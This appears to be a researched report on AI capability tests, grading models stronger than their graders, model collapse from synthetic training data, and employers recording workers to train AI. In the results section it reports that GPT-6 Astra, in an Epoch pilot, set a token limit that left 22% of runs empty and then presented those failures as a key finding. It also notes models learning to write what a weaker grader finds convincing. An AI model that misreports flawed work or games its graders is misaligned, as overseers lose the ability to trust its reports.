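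In the first official run, with a budget of $300 for each attempt, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures and four other models settled none. By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But writing a proof in Lean can add a lot of work. One AI-generated proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

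### Results on real work

Models of the same generation did much worse on Epoch's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would an employee's. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

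*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

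Epoch's choice of tasks makes the headline result look worse for the models. In the October round, Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. A test that drops tasks once a model can do them will keep showing that models fail the rest.

The October standard also required a model to meet every criterion before Epoch would hand over the task. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. If it met each one 97% of the time, it would meet all 20 54% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but a model could still go quite suddenly from failing nearly every task to passing many.

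AI agents have improved quickly at freelance work, though from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index in which people compare AI's work on real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects at the index's launch, and the best now does so on 15.8%.

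The contrast between mathematics and Epoch's tasks fits the idea that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. But Epoch's tasks also require more context and tool use than a problem with a single answer, so the lack of an exact check may explain only part of the contrast.

### Grading a model that outperforms its graders

In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch had earlier known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath's problems and had assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the problems, Epoch addressed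 errors in 42% of the whole set.

A mathematician can settle such a dispute by working through the problem again. In law or medicine, a grader who knows less than the model may be unable to tell a mistake from an insight. Training on that grader's judgments could teach the model to write what the grader finds convincing. Yang Hui He, a mathematician at the Berkeley meeting, told Scientific American that o4-mini had "mastered proof by intimidation" because it wrote so confidently.

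A model can perform better than the grader whose labels it learns from. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels, including incorrect ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With a training method that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks, far above the model that supplied the labels. It did less well at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to professional judgement.

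AI can also help the grader. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they couldn't read, while two models argued for different answers and quoted passages as evidence. The people judging the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without it. In another 2024 experiment, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also reported faults that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

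The story and the code both had facts the researchers could check. Professional work often doesn't, so researchers compare a model's grades with an expert's. Scale AI describes JudgeEval, which does this for models that grade attempts to reproduce research papers. Such a test treats the expert's grade as correct, so a model that caught a mistake the expert had missed would lose marks. Planting known errors in the work, as OpenAI also did with code, avoids this problem, at least for the kinds of error someone thinks to plant.

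A grader can be weaker than the model it marks if an expert has already written down what to look for. OpenAI says HealthBench Professional normally uses GPT-5.4 as the grader, even for newer models. Leaving the judgement entirely to a model is riskier. In the November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer used those models to choose training examples for that kind of work, the next model might learn their weaknesses.

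### Will developers keep buying expertise?

Foody argues that demand will grow partly because companies can train an open model for their own needs with a fraction of the resources a leading developer uses. Each company would then want data about its own procedures and standards, and data made for one might be of little use to another.

New tests still use many experts. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to make just 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. Esposito and Zhang's theory of tests implies that such sets will keep getting more expensive to replace.

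David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took the opposite view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that models trained on human data and human judgement can't go far beyond what people already know. They expect models to learn mainly by acting and observing measurable results, such as a student's exam score or a company's profit. Such results often arrive slowly and have many causes, so for much professional work this is still a prediction.

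The two sides disagree partly about what a model's failures imply. A failed task creates demand for experts only if expert data is the best way to fix the problem. Fixing GPT-6 Astra's error with the token limit might require a rubric written by an experienced researcher. Or the model might learn to avoid such errors by running thousands of experiments in an environment that checks its conclusions.

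If each expert task yields 80 solutions, total expert work grows only if developers want more than 80 times as many solutions as when experts wrote them all. So far, spending has kept growing despite these methods. Self-Instruct appeared in 2022, yet Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was running at more than three times its 2025 rate. Some of that growth may have come from taking business from competitors, and much of the money may now pay for rubrics and environments instead of written answers.

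FrontierMath gives some support to both views. When Tier 4 became too easy for models, Epoch AI wanted a new test, as the sellers would predict. But the new Erdős test weakens the assumption that harder questions need ever more skilled authors, because Bloom could choose conjectures that nobody knew how to solve. The 2025 symposium alone was to bring together several dozen mathematicians, and Epoch AI expected each to prepare a problem based on a technique from their own research. For the Erdős test, it needed one mathematician to choose the conjectures and check some of the statements.

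## Does training on model output make models worse?

Synthetic data can turn a small amount of expert work into a much larger training set, but a model trained on it also picks up the mistakes and gaps of the model that wrote it. If this repeats with each new model, the damage might build up. Researchers call this buildup model collapse, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* made the idea widely known.

### The *Nature* experiment

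In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and repeated the process.

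They measured quality by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, which trained only on model-written text, did worse than the first but still learned part of the task. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 papers on collapse, examined the results in an earlier version of the paper on this experiment, where perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

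The writing deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture. The fifth generation listed languages from English to Kyrgyz, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Overall, later models wrote more of the text the first model was most likely to produce, along with some it would never have produced.

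Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that can build up in this way. The main one is statistical error, which arises because any finite sample leaves things out by chance. Another is the limited range of shapes a model can represent. For example, a single bell curve can't fit data with two peaks, however much data there is. The third is the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible model.

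The experiment was a severe test because nobody checked or selected the output, and the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which discourages unusual wording. But *SynthSentry* (2026) cites similar experiments in which image generators and code models also got worse.

### Losing variety from a bell curve

The statistical error doesn't require a neural network. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Fit a new curve to them, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄:

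v = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

The sample mean lies in the middle of the numbers that happened to come up, so they are closer to it than to the true mean. Measuring from x̄ instead of μ reduces the average squared distance by exactly (x̄ − μ)², which has an expected value of σ²/n. Therefore

E[v] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) σ²

The next round starts from v and shrinks it by the same factor on average, so after t rounds

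E[v_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ²

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, about 99% is left.

The lost variance becomes error in the mean. Each fitted mean differs slightly from the previous one, and after 100 rounds with n = 100 the expected squared error of the mean is 63% of σ², so the final curve is probably off-centre as well as too narrow.

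Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. If the variance falls by half in one round and rises by half in the next, the average change is zero, but only 75% of the original variance remains. For n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of the variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ².

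### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model writes 10,000 patient records each round, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in those records exactly. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the sequence can generate it.

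| Frequency of the disease | Chance it is gone after 1 round | Chance it is gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 84% |

The rarest disease disappears from the records within 10 rounds in 84% of runs. In the other 16%, it appears on average about six times as often as it should.

Language models can give some probability to things missing from their data, partly by generalising from related cases, so their losses should be slower and less complete than those of a model that only counts frequencies. But the order of loss still matters for expertise, because specialists are often paid for handling rare cases, as the micro1 pay data showed. A model could lose its knowledge of such cases with almost no change in its average score. The loss might not show in its prose either, since *SynthSentry* notes that fluency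 lasts longer than factual accuracy in these experiments.

Some of this loss can occur in a single round of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that small models distilled from larger ones often fail on rare knowledge.

The damage can also start before the final model is trained. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, used a dataset with 4,088 gene-expression measurements for each of only 71 samples. With so many measurements, researchers usually first select those most closely related to the outcome they want to predict. When each generation of model supplied the outcomes for the next, this step selected increasingly different genes. Training the final model on real outcomes didn't repair the damage, because a model can't use a gene that was already removed.

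### Keeping the old data

In both calculations above, each round's data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers add the new data to the old instead. They studied a linear model with d inputs, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of them. Each round adds T examples whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected squared error is

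c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If new data replaces old, every round adds another c, and the error after n rounds is n × c. If the data accumulates, round i supplies only 1/i of the dataset it joins. Its noise therefore moves the fitted weights by only 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

The improvement doesn't come only from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but making each new synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

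| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of c, the first model's error. To keep the error bounded without the old data, a developer would have to increase the size of the synthetic set more than proportionally to the number of rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes this condition from earlier work. If the set grew with the square of the round number, the error would again stay below about 1.64c, but round 100 would need 10,000 times as much data as round 1.

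Accumulating data limits the harm in this setup, but the synthetic data doesn't improve the model. By round 10, the model has trained on ten batches. If all ten had been real, its error would have been about 0.1c instead of 1.55c. The nine synthetic batches add noise but no new information about the true weights.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The models learned from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data was synthetic. When model output replaced the stories each round, the loss on held-out stories increased, and it increased faster when the models generated text with less randomness. Keeping all the earlier stories alongside the new ones held the loss steady or lowered it.

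The results for images were less reassuring. With a generator of human faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error considerably but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include less common details such as glasses, even though the original photographs stayed in the dataset.

### When accumulation is not enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether adding more data keeps improving a model if a fixed share of it is synthetic. Suppose a share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule, with weights w₂ instead of the true weights w₁. Given unlimited data, a linear model learns the average of the two rules, weighted by their shares. Its squared error is then

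p² × |w₂ − w₁|²

More data with the same mixture can't reduce this error. Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger datasets stop helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. At 1%, the remaining error in this formula is only a ten-thousandth of the squared difference between the rules, while at 50% it is a quarter.

Whether that matters depends on how accurate the model would otherwise be. Suppose the squared difference is 1 and the sampling error is 1,000/n for n examples. The error from synthetic data then equals the sampling error at 4,000 examples if half the data is synthetic, and at 10 million if 1% is. A developer with a huge dataset could therefore run into a limit that a small experiment would not reveal. The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although this can reverse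 for models that are very large relative to their data.

This doesn't contradict the result on accumulation. An error can stay below 1.64 times its starting value and still never fall to zero.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that for maximum-likelihood models in general, accumulating data across rounds can keep the error small even as the share of real data approaches zero, as long as each round supplies enough examples. The required number grows very slowly with the number of rounds. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters makes only a small change in what it generates.

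They also construct a case that breaks this condition. The real data is a set of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted model can also place a tiny amount of probability between 2 and 3, and put part of this in an extremely narrow spike. The first model is almost perfect, but however large the sample, there is a fixed chance that one of its synthetic numbers will fall between 2 and 3. The spike fits that number so well that the second model shifts a substantial amount of probability towards it, even though all the real data is still in the training set.

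Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. Their work makes a sudden collapse under accumulation look unlikely, but it also shows that no guarantee can cover every kind of model.

In practice, developers also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network of models and data sources. Suppose one model learns only from its own output, and another developer's model learns from that output and a steady supply of human text. By the paper's definition, both models collapse, because the second keeps taking in the first's errors. If the first model also received human text each round, neither would collapse. A model trained entirely on the output of a teacher model that doesn't change also avoids this kind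 of drift.

Repeated training on generated data may preserve structure in some settings. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The paper's networks are much simpler than language models.

### What counts as collapse?

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use. Three define it by the average error on real data: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or growth without limit. Four define it by the model's output, which may lose nearly all its variety, lose or blur together whole categories, lose rare cases, or include things that don't belong to the real data. The last defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

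The accumulating linear model at round 10 shows how much depends on the definition.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the error higher than the first model's? | Yes, by 55% |
| Will it grow without limit? | No, it stays below about 1.64 times the first model's |
| Is it higher than with the same amount of real data? | Yes, about 15 times as high |

Researchers have disagreed over experimental results for this reason. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that even the OPT-125m result counts as collapse under only some of the definitions, because the later models produced text the original would not have.

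They consider replacement unrealistic for pretraining, because nobody deletes the web after training a model. They also work out how many rounds of replacement it would take to reduce a model to a single output. In a simple model based on counted frequencies, that number grows in proportion to the amount and variety of the data. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

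Rare knowledge would be lost much sooner. The chance of losing a fact depends on how many copies of it are expected in each round's data, not on the size of the dataset. In the same simple model, a fact with one expected copy has an 84% chance of being gone after ten rounds, even if the dataset is as large as the web. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly. They don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error.

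The forecast is about pretraining, but developers use most commissioned expert data in post-training. Post-training datasets are far smaller, and developers may well replace old examples with better ones from the latest model. That is closer to the replacement experiments, except that developers usually check the new examples before using them.

### What a verifier adds

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study training in which a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example and the next model learns only from the accepted ones. Their theory again uses a linear model. The true weights are θ*, and the verifier's own idea of them is θ_c. The verifier accepts an answer y to a question x if

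|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here xᵀθ_c is the verifier's predicted answer, r sets the verifier's strictness, and σ_c accounts for ordinary noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

A yes or no is enough to move the model. Its answers are scattered around its current estimate, and the verifier accepts more of those near its own. The average accepted answer is therefore closer to θ_c than the model was, and so is the next model. After k rounds, with ρ a number below 1,

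E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round. The model then converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is right. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same θ_c.

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 mg, but the pharmacist checking the answers thinks it is 110 mg. Each round of training moves the model's answer 30% of the way towards the pharmacist's figure.

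| Model's initial dose | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mg | 82.0 | 100.4 | 108.9 | 110 |
| 140 mg | 131.0 | 117.2 | 110.8 | 110 |
| 105 mg | 106.5 | 108.8 | 109.9 | 110 |

The model that starts at 70 mg is almost exactly right after four rounds and then gets worse. The one that starts at 140 mg improves throughout but never gets below 110. The model that starts at 105 mg is already more accurate than the pharmacist, so verification makes it worse from the first round. A developer who tested only the first few rounds might conclude that a biased verifier was working well.

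If the pharmacist knew the right dose, all three models would converge to it. This would take more than one round, however many answers each model wrote, because the pharmacist can only choose among answers scattered around that model's current estimate.

To test the theory, Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. They then used a filter to keep the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit, and trained the generator on those images. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without filtering, quality fell sharply, and with weak filters it stopped improving early or got worse.

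They also trained a small language model to summarise news articles. In each round, it learned from the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score stayed roughly where it had started for all 15 rounds.

These gains still depended on human data, because the filters used it to select the better-than-average outputs that the models then learned from. The strongest digit filter had been trained on 60,000 real images, and the news filter compared each summary with one a person had written.

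Even a perfect verifier can't help much if the model gives nearly the same wrong answer every time. Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of randomness in the generated answers can improve the next model. In their linear setting, when training updates all the weights and the acceptance threshold is half the scale of the randomness, the squared error carried over from the old model falls to roughly a sixteenth of its previous value. If too few examples pass, though, new sampling error cancels the gain.

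A verifier can also remove the rare cases it was supposed to preserve. In the digit experiment, the filter disproportionately rejected kinds of images that were hard to generate. A doctor who has never seen an unusual disease might reject a correct diagnosis of it, and every later model would then learn from data without that diagnosis.

Verifiers also go out of date. If new research changed the correct dose to 90 mg, the pharmacist's error would grow from 10 mg to 20 mg even though the verifier had not changed. A developer would have to pay someone with current knowledge to correct the verifier. This is a better argument for continuing demand for expert work than the fear that models will turn to gibberish, though it applies only to fields where knowledge changes.

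### Mixing human and synthetic text at scale

Most collapse experiments use small models and many rounds of training. Developers deciding how much synthetic text to include in their next model's training data need larger experiments with a single round. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues reported on more than 1,000 language models they had trained on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones.

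The kind of synthetic text also mattered. Models trained only on machine-written textbooks had noticeably higher losses in many subject areas, especially with small amounts of data, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased text showed no such decline at the scales considered, probably because a textbook written from scratch, unlike a rephrased page, contains only what the model already knows and tends to write.

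About 40% of the pretraining text for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic, and the model was strong at mathematics and reasoning for its size. A more capable model generated much of that synthetic text, starting from human-written material, so the process was closer to distillation than to a model training on its own output. Variety among the sources may also help. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 finding that relying on a few synthetic sources, instead of many, makes a model more fragile.

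These results support using a substantial share of synthetic text, but they don't show what would happen if developers repeated the process over ten generations of large models.

### Has collapse happened to a deployed model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented model collapse in a deployed model. The evidence for it comes from experiments and mathematics, and the leading models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread across the web. Economists who assume that AI will deteriorate without a constant supply of new human data are therefore going beyond the evidence.

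Mild model collapse could go unnoticed. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list warning signs such as fewer distinct phrases, higher probabilities for common words, and an early decline in performance on rare topics. Outsiders can measure these in a released model, but they can't easily identify the cause because developers rarely publish their training data.

Ordinary post-training can also make output more uniform. In an experiment published in 2024, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone, while people who used GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback, did not. Less varied writing alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned from too much synthetic data.

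Shumailov and colleagues expect data from real human interactions to become more valuable as machine-written text spreads, and they think whoever collected human text early has an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already have large stores of human text. An expert whose articles are in those stores gains no bargaining power from the threat of model collapse, since the developer can keep using the old copies. She has more to offer if she knows something the stores don't contain, such as a recent change in practice or a disease that few people have written about.

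Her work also has to be her own. If she submits a chatbot's answers, as some data workers do, the developer may give extra weight to the errors it bought her work to correct.

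## What does a worker lose when the employer records how the work is done?

Workers constantly learn from recent changes and unusual cases that nobody has written down. An employer normally has to keep the worker to benefit from this knowledge. A claims handler, for example, may know which garages inflate their repair bills. Her insurer would lose that knowledge if she left, so she can ask for more pay.

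Suppose an insurer keeps a claims handler's emails, notes and screen recordings, and trains a model on them. The model will probably miss some of what she knows, but the insurer owns whatever it captures and can apply that to every claim at once, even after she leaves. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes this as a change from renting expertise to owning it. The insurer still pays her for the work she did, but it has less reason to pay her well next year.

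Other scholars focus on power and ownership. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for the coercive collection of workers' data to automate their work and eventually displace them. In *From human capital to asset ownership*, Tholen (2026) argues that AI's effect on graduates depends on what it can do and on who owns it and collects the returns.

### What employers record

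Many employers already have records that can train a model, though they have mostly used them to supervise people. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way and 75% said they collected data with monitoring tools. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, has a language model, NYUTron, trained on ten years of its doctors' and nurses' clinical notes. Companies that build customer-service models often ask clients for recordings of their best performers so that the model can copy how those workers solve problems.

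Meta recorded its staff specifically to train AI. In April 2026 it told US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software also took periodic snapshots of their screens. Staff could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work," according to a memo quoted in eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training*.

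Meta explained that its models were good at coding but still had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Its larger aim appears in a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, where Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but Reuters reported that it was planning to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide.

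At first, employees couldn't opt out. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing the BBC). On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta had paused the programme because people across the company could see the data. An engineer had discovered the problem, and the exposed data included private conversations (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but did not say whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

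Almost anyone at Meta could show a model how to use a dropdown menu, so one employee's refusal would have made little difference to the company. The same recordings could also show how an experienced engineer tracks down a fault, which far fewer people could demonstrate.

AI developers can also get records of work done for other companies. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past or current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that contractors had to include the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and that OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. OpenAI provided a tool for removing confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, describes the project as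 a way to test models on real tasks. Here the worker is paid for the record, but she may be selling something her former employer considers its own, and colleagues who helped produce it get nothing.

### How a recording lowers pay

Cullen and colleagues model the loss with one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker separately over the wage. The workers then do their jobs and decide how much of their knowledge to reveal. Records from the first period train an AI, which the firm can use in the second period to fill a job if it can't agree on a wage with a worker. The AI might do the job alone or help a less skilled person do it.

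The AI matters because it improves the firm's outside option, meaning what the firm gets if there is no agreement. The worker's wage in the second period is

w = γ × (θ − α), or zero if α is greater than θ

Here θ is what the worker produces, α is what the AI would produce in her job, and γ is her share of the gain from agreement.

Take two identical workers who each produce 100 and split the gains equally with the firm, so γ is ½. Without AI, an unfilled post produces nothing. Reaching an agreement is worth 100, and each worker earns 50 in both periods. Now suppose that an AI trained on either worker's records would produce 60 in an unfilled post. In the second period an agreement adds only 40 to what the firm could get anyway, so the wage is

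(100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 20

The firm's share of the 100 rises from 50 to 80. Both workers keep their jobs and produce as much as before. The AI never does any work, but their pay falls because the firm could use it.

### Why workers hold back

A worker who expects this has a reason to reveal less in the first period. She might leave a procedure undocumented, discuss a difficult client on a channel the employer doesn't monitor, or hide how she uses a chatbot. Concealing her work takes effort, and in the model it also lowers her current output, because one number represents both what she produces and what the firm records.

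Suppose the AI can produce 60% of the best contribution on record. Each worker can contribute the full 100, or hold back and contribute 50, which takes effort equivalent to 5 in earnings. Suppose also that a worker's colleague is holding back. If she contributes everything, the AI's output rises to 60 and she later earns 20. If she holds back too, the AI produces 30 and she later earns 35. Holding back earns her 15 more, which outweighs the effort of 5, so she holds back.

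If her colleague has already revealed everything, the AI will produce 60 whatever she does. She would lose 5 by holding back and gain nothing. The workers end up either both sharing or both holding back, because in each case neither can do better by switching alone. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each worker gains less from secrecy when the others reveal more.

Holding back is rational for each worker but leaves both poorer. The firm expects each of them to produce 50 in the first period instead of 100, so it agrees to a wage of only 27.5. After the cost of her effort, each worker earns 22.5 in the first period and 35 in the second, a total of 57.5, compared with 70 if both had shared. The firm also loses. It makes 87.5 from each worker over the two periods, compared with 100 if the AI had never existed, so it would have gained by convincing its staff that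 it would not train on their work.

In the paper's extreme case, workers lose nothing by withholding what they know. They then reveal nothing, the firm produces nothing in the first period, and everyone is worse off than without AI. This result holds only if the AI never outperforms the workers. A better AI could later add enough output to make up for what the firm lost in the first period.

### Why individual ownership can fail

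One remedy is to let each worker own the records of her work, so that an employer needs her permission to use them. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson recommend something similar in a 2026 proposal for The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington. They want the law to support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output, to discourage what they call "expertise theft."

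In the model, owning their records does stop workers from holding back, because a fuller record can only raise the price its owner gets. But ownership does little for a worker's later wage if a colleague knows the same things. Suppose one of the two workers refuses to work or to license her records in the second period. The firm still has her colleague's records, so the AI can still produce 60 in her post. An agreement with her is still worth 40, and she gets 20. Her own records put her colleague in the same position. Each worker's sale lowers the other's wage, and neither takes that into account when she sells.

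With only two workers, each gets part of the loss back in advance. If the firm had just one worker's records, that worker could withdraw them and would earn 50 in the second period instead of 20. A second set of records therefore saves the firm 30, and its supplier gets half of that saving, 15, on top of her usual first-period wage of 50. With three or more identical workers, the firm always has a spare set and pays nothing extra. This is why the paper's proof that individual ownership leaves workers worse off than no AI assumes at least three workers. With that many, the result holds even if the workers have all the bargaining power.

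Now suppose the workers bargain as a group over both their wages and their records. If the talks fail, the firm has no workers and no AI, so an agreement is worth the full 200. The group gets half, and each worker earns 50 again.

The figures below follow from the paper's equations, counting both periods equally and deducting the cost of holding back.

| Arrangement | Worker's first period | Worker's second period | Worker's total | Firm's total per worker |
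|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm owns the records, workers share | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Firm owns the records, workers hold back | 22.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Each owns her records, two workers | 65 | 20 | 85 | 115 |
| Each owns her records, three or more workers | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Workers own the records jointly | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Joint bargaining matters even more if the AI becomes better than the workers. Suppose it could raise the output of each post to 120. If the firm owned the records, the later wage would be zero, because the AI could produce just as much without the worker. A group that controlled the records would get half of the total output of 240, or 60 each.

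### Does the result depend on its assumptions?

The wage drops to 20 under individual ownership only because one worker's records can replace the other's. If the AI needed both workers' records to function, either worker could block it, and individual ownership would also restore a wage of 50. This might be the case for a team whose members each know a different part of a process.

A worker with unique knowledge can avoid a loss even if the firm owns the records. Suppose there is only one worker, and she knows what the recording is for. Employing her in the first period gives the firm an AI that lets it pay her 30 less in the second. Solving the paper's bargaining equations for this case gives her a wage of 80 in the first period and 20 in the second, the same total of 100 that she would earn without AI. The people with the most to lose may therefore be competent workers whose colleagues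 know much the same things, rather than rare specialists. But a specialist has to negotiate before the recording starts, because if she learns its purpose afterwards, the firm already has what it would have paid her for.

The model also assumes that the firm can't commit in the first period to a wage in the second. If it could guarantee 50 later, nobody would have a reason to hold back. A long contract or a large severance payment might provide part of that guarantee. A promise about data is harder to rely on, because workers can't easily check what happens to a copy. Meta had assured its staff that their recordings were "not used for any other purpose," according to Toohey, yet people throughout the company could see them.

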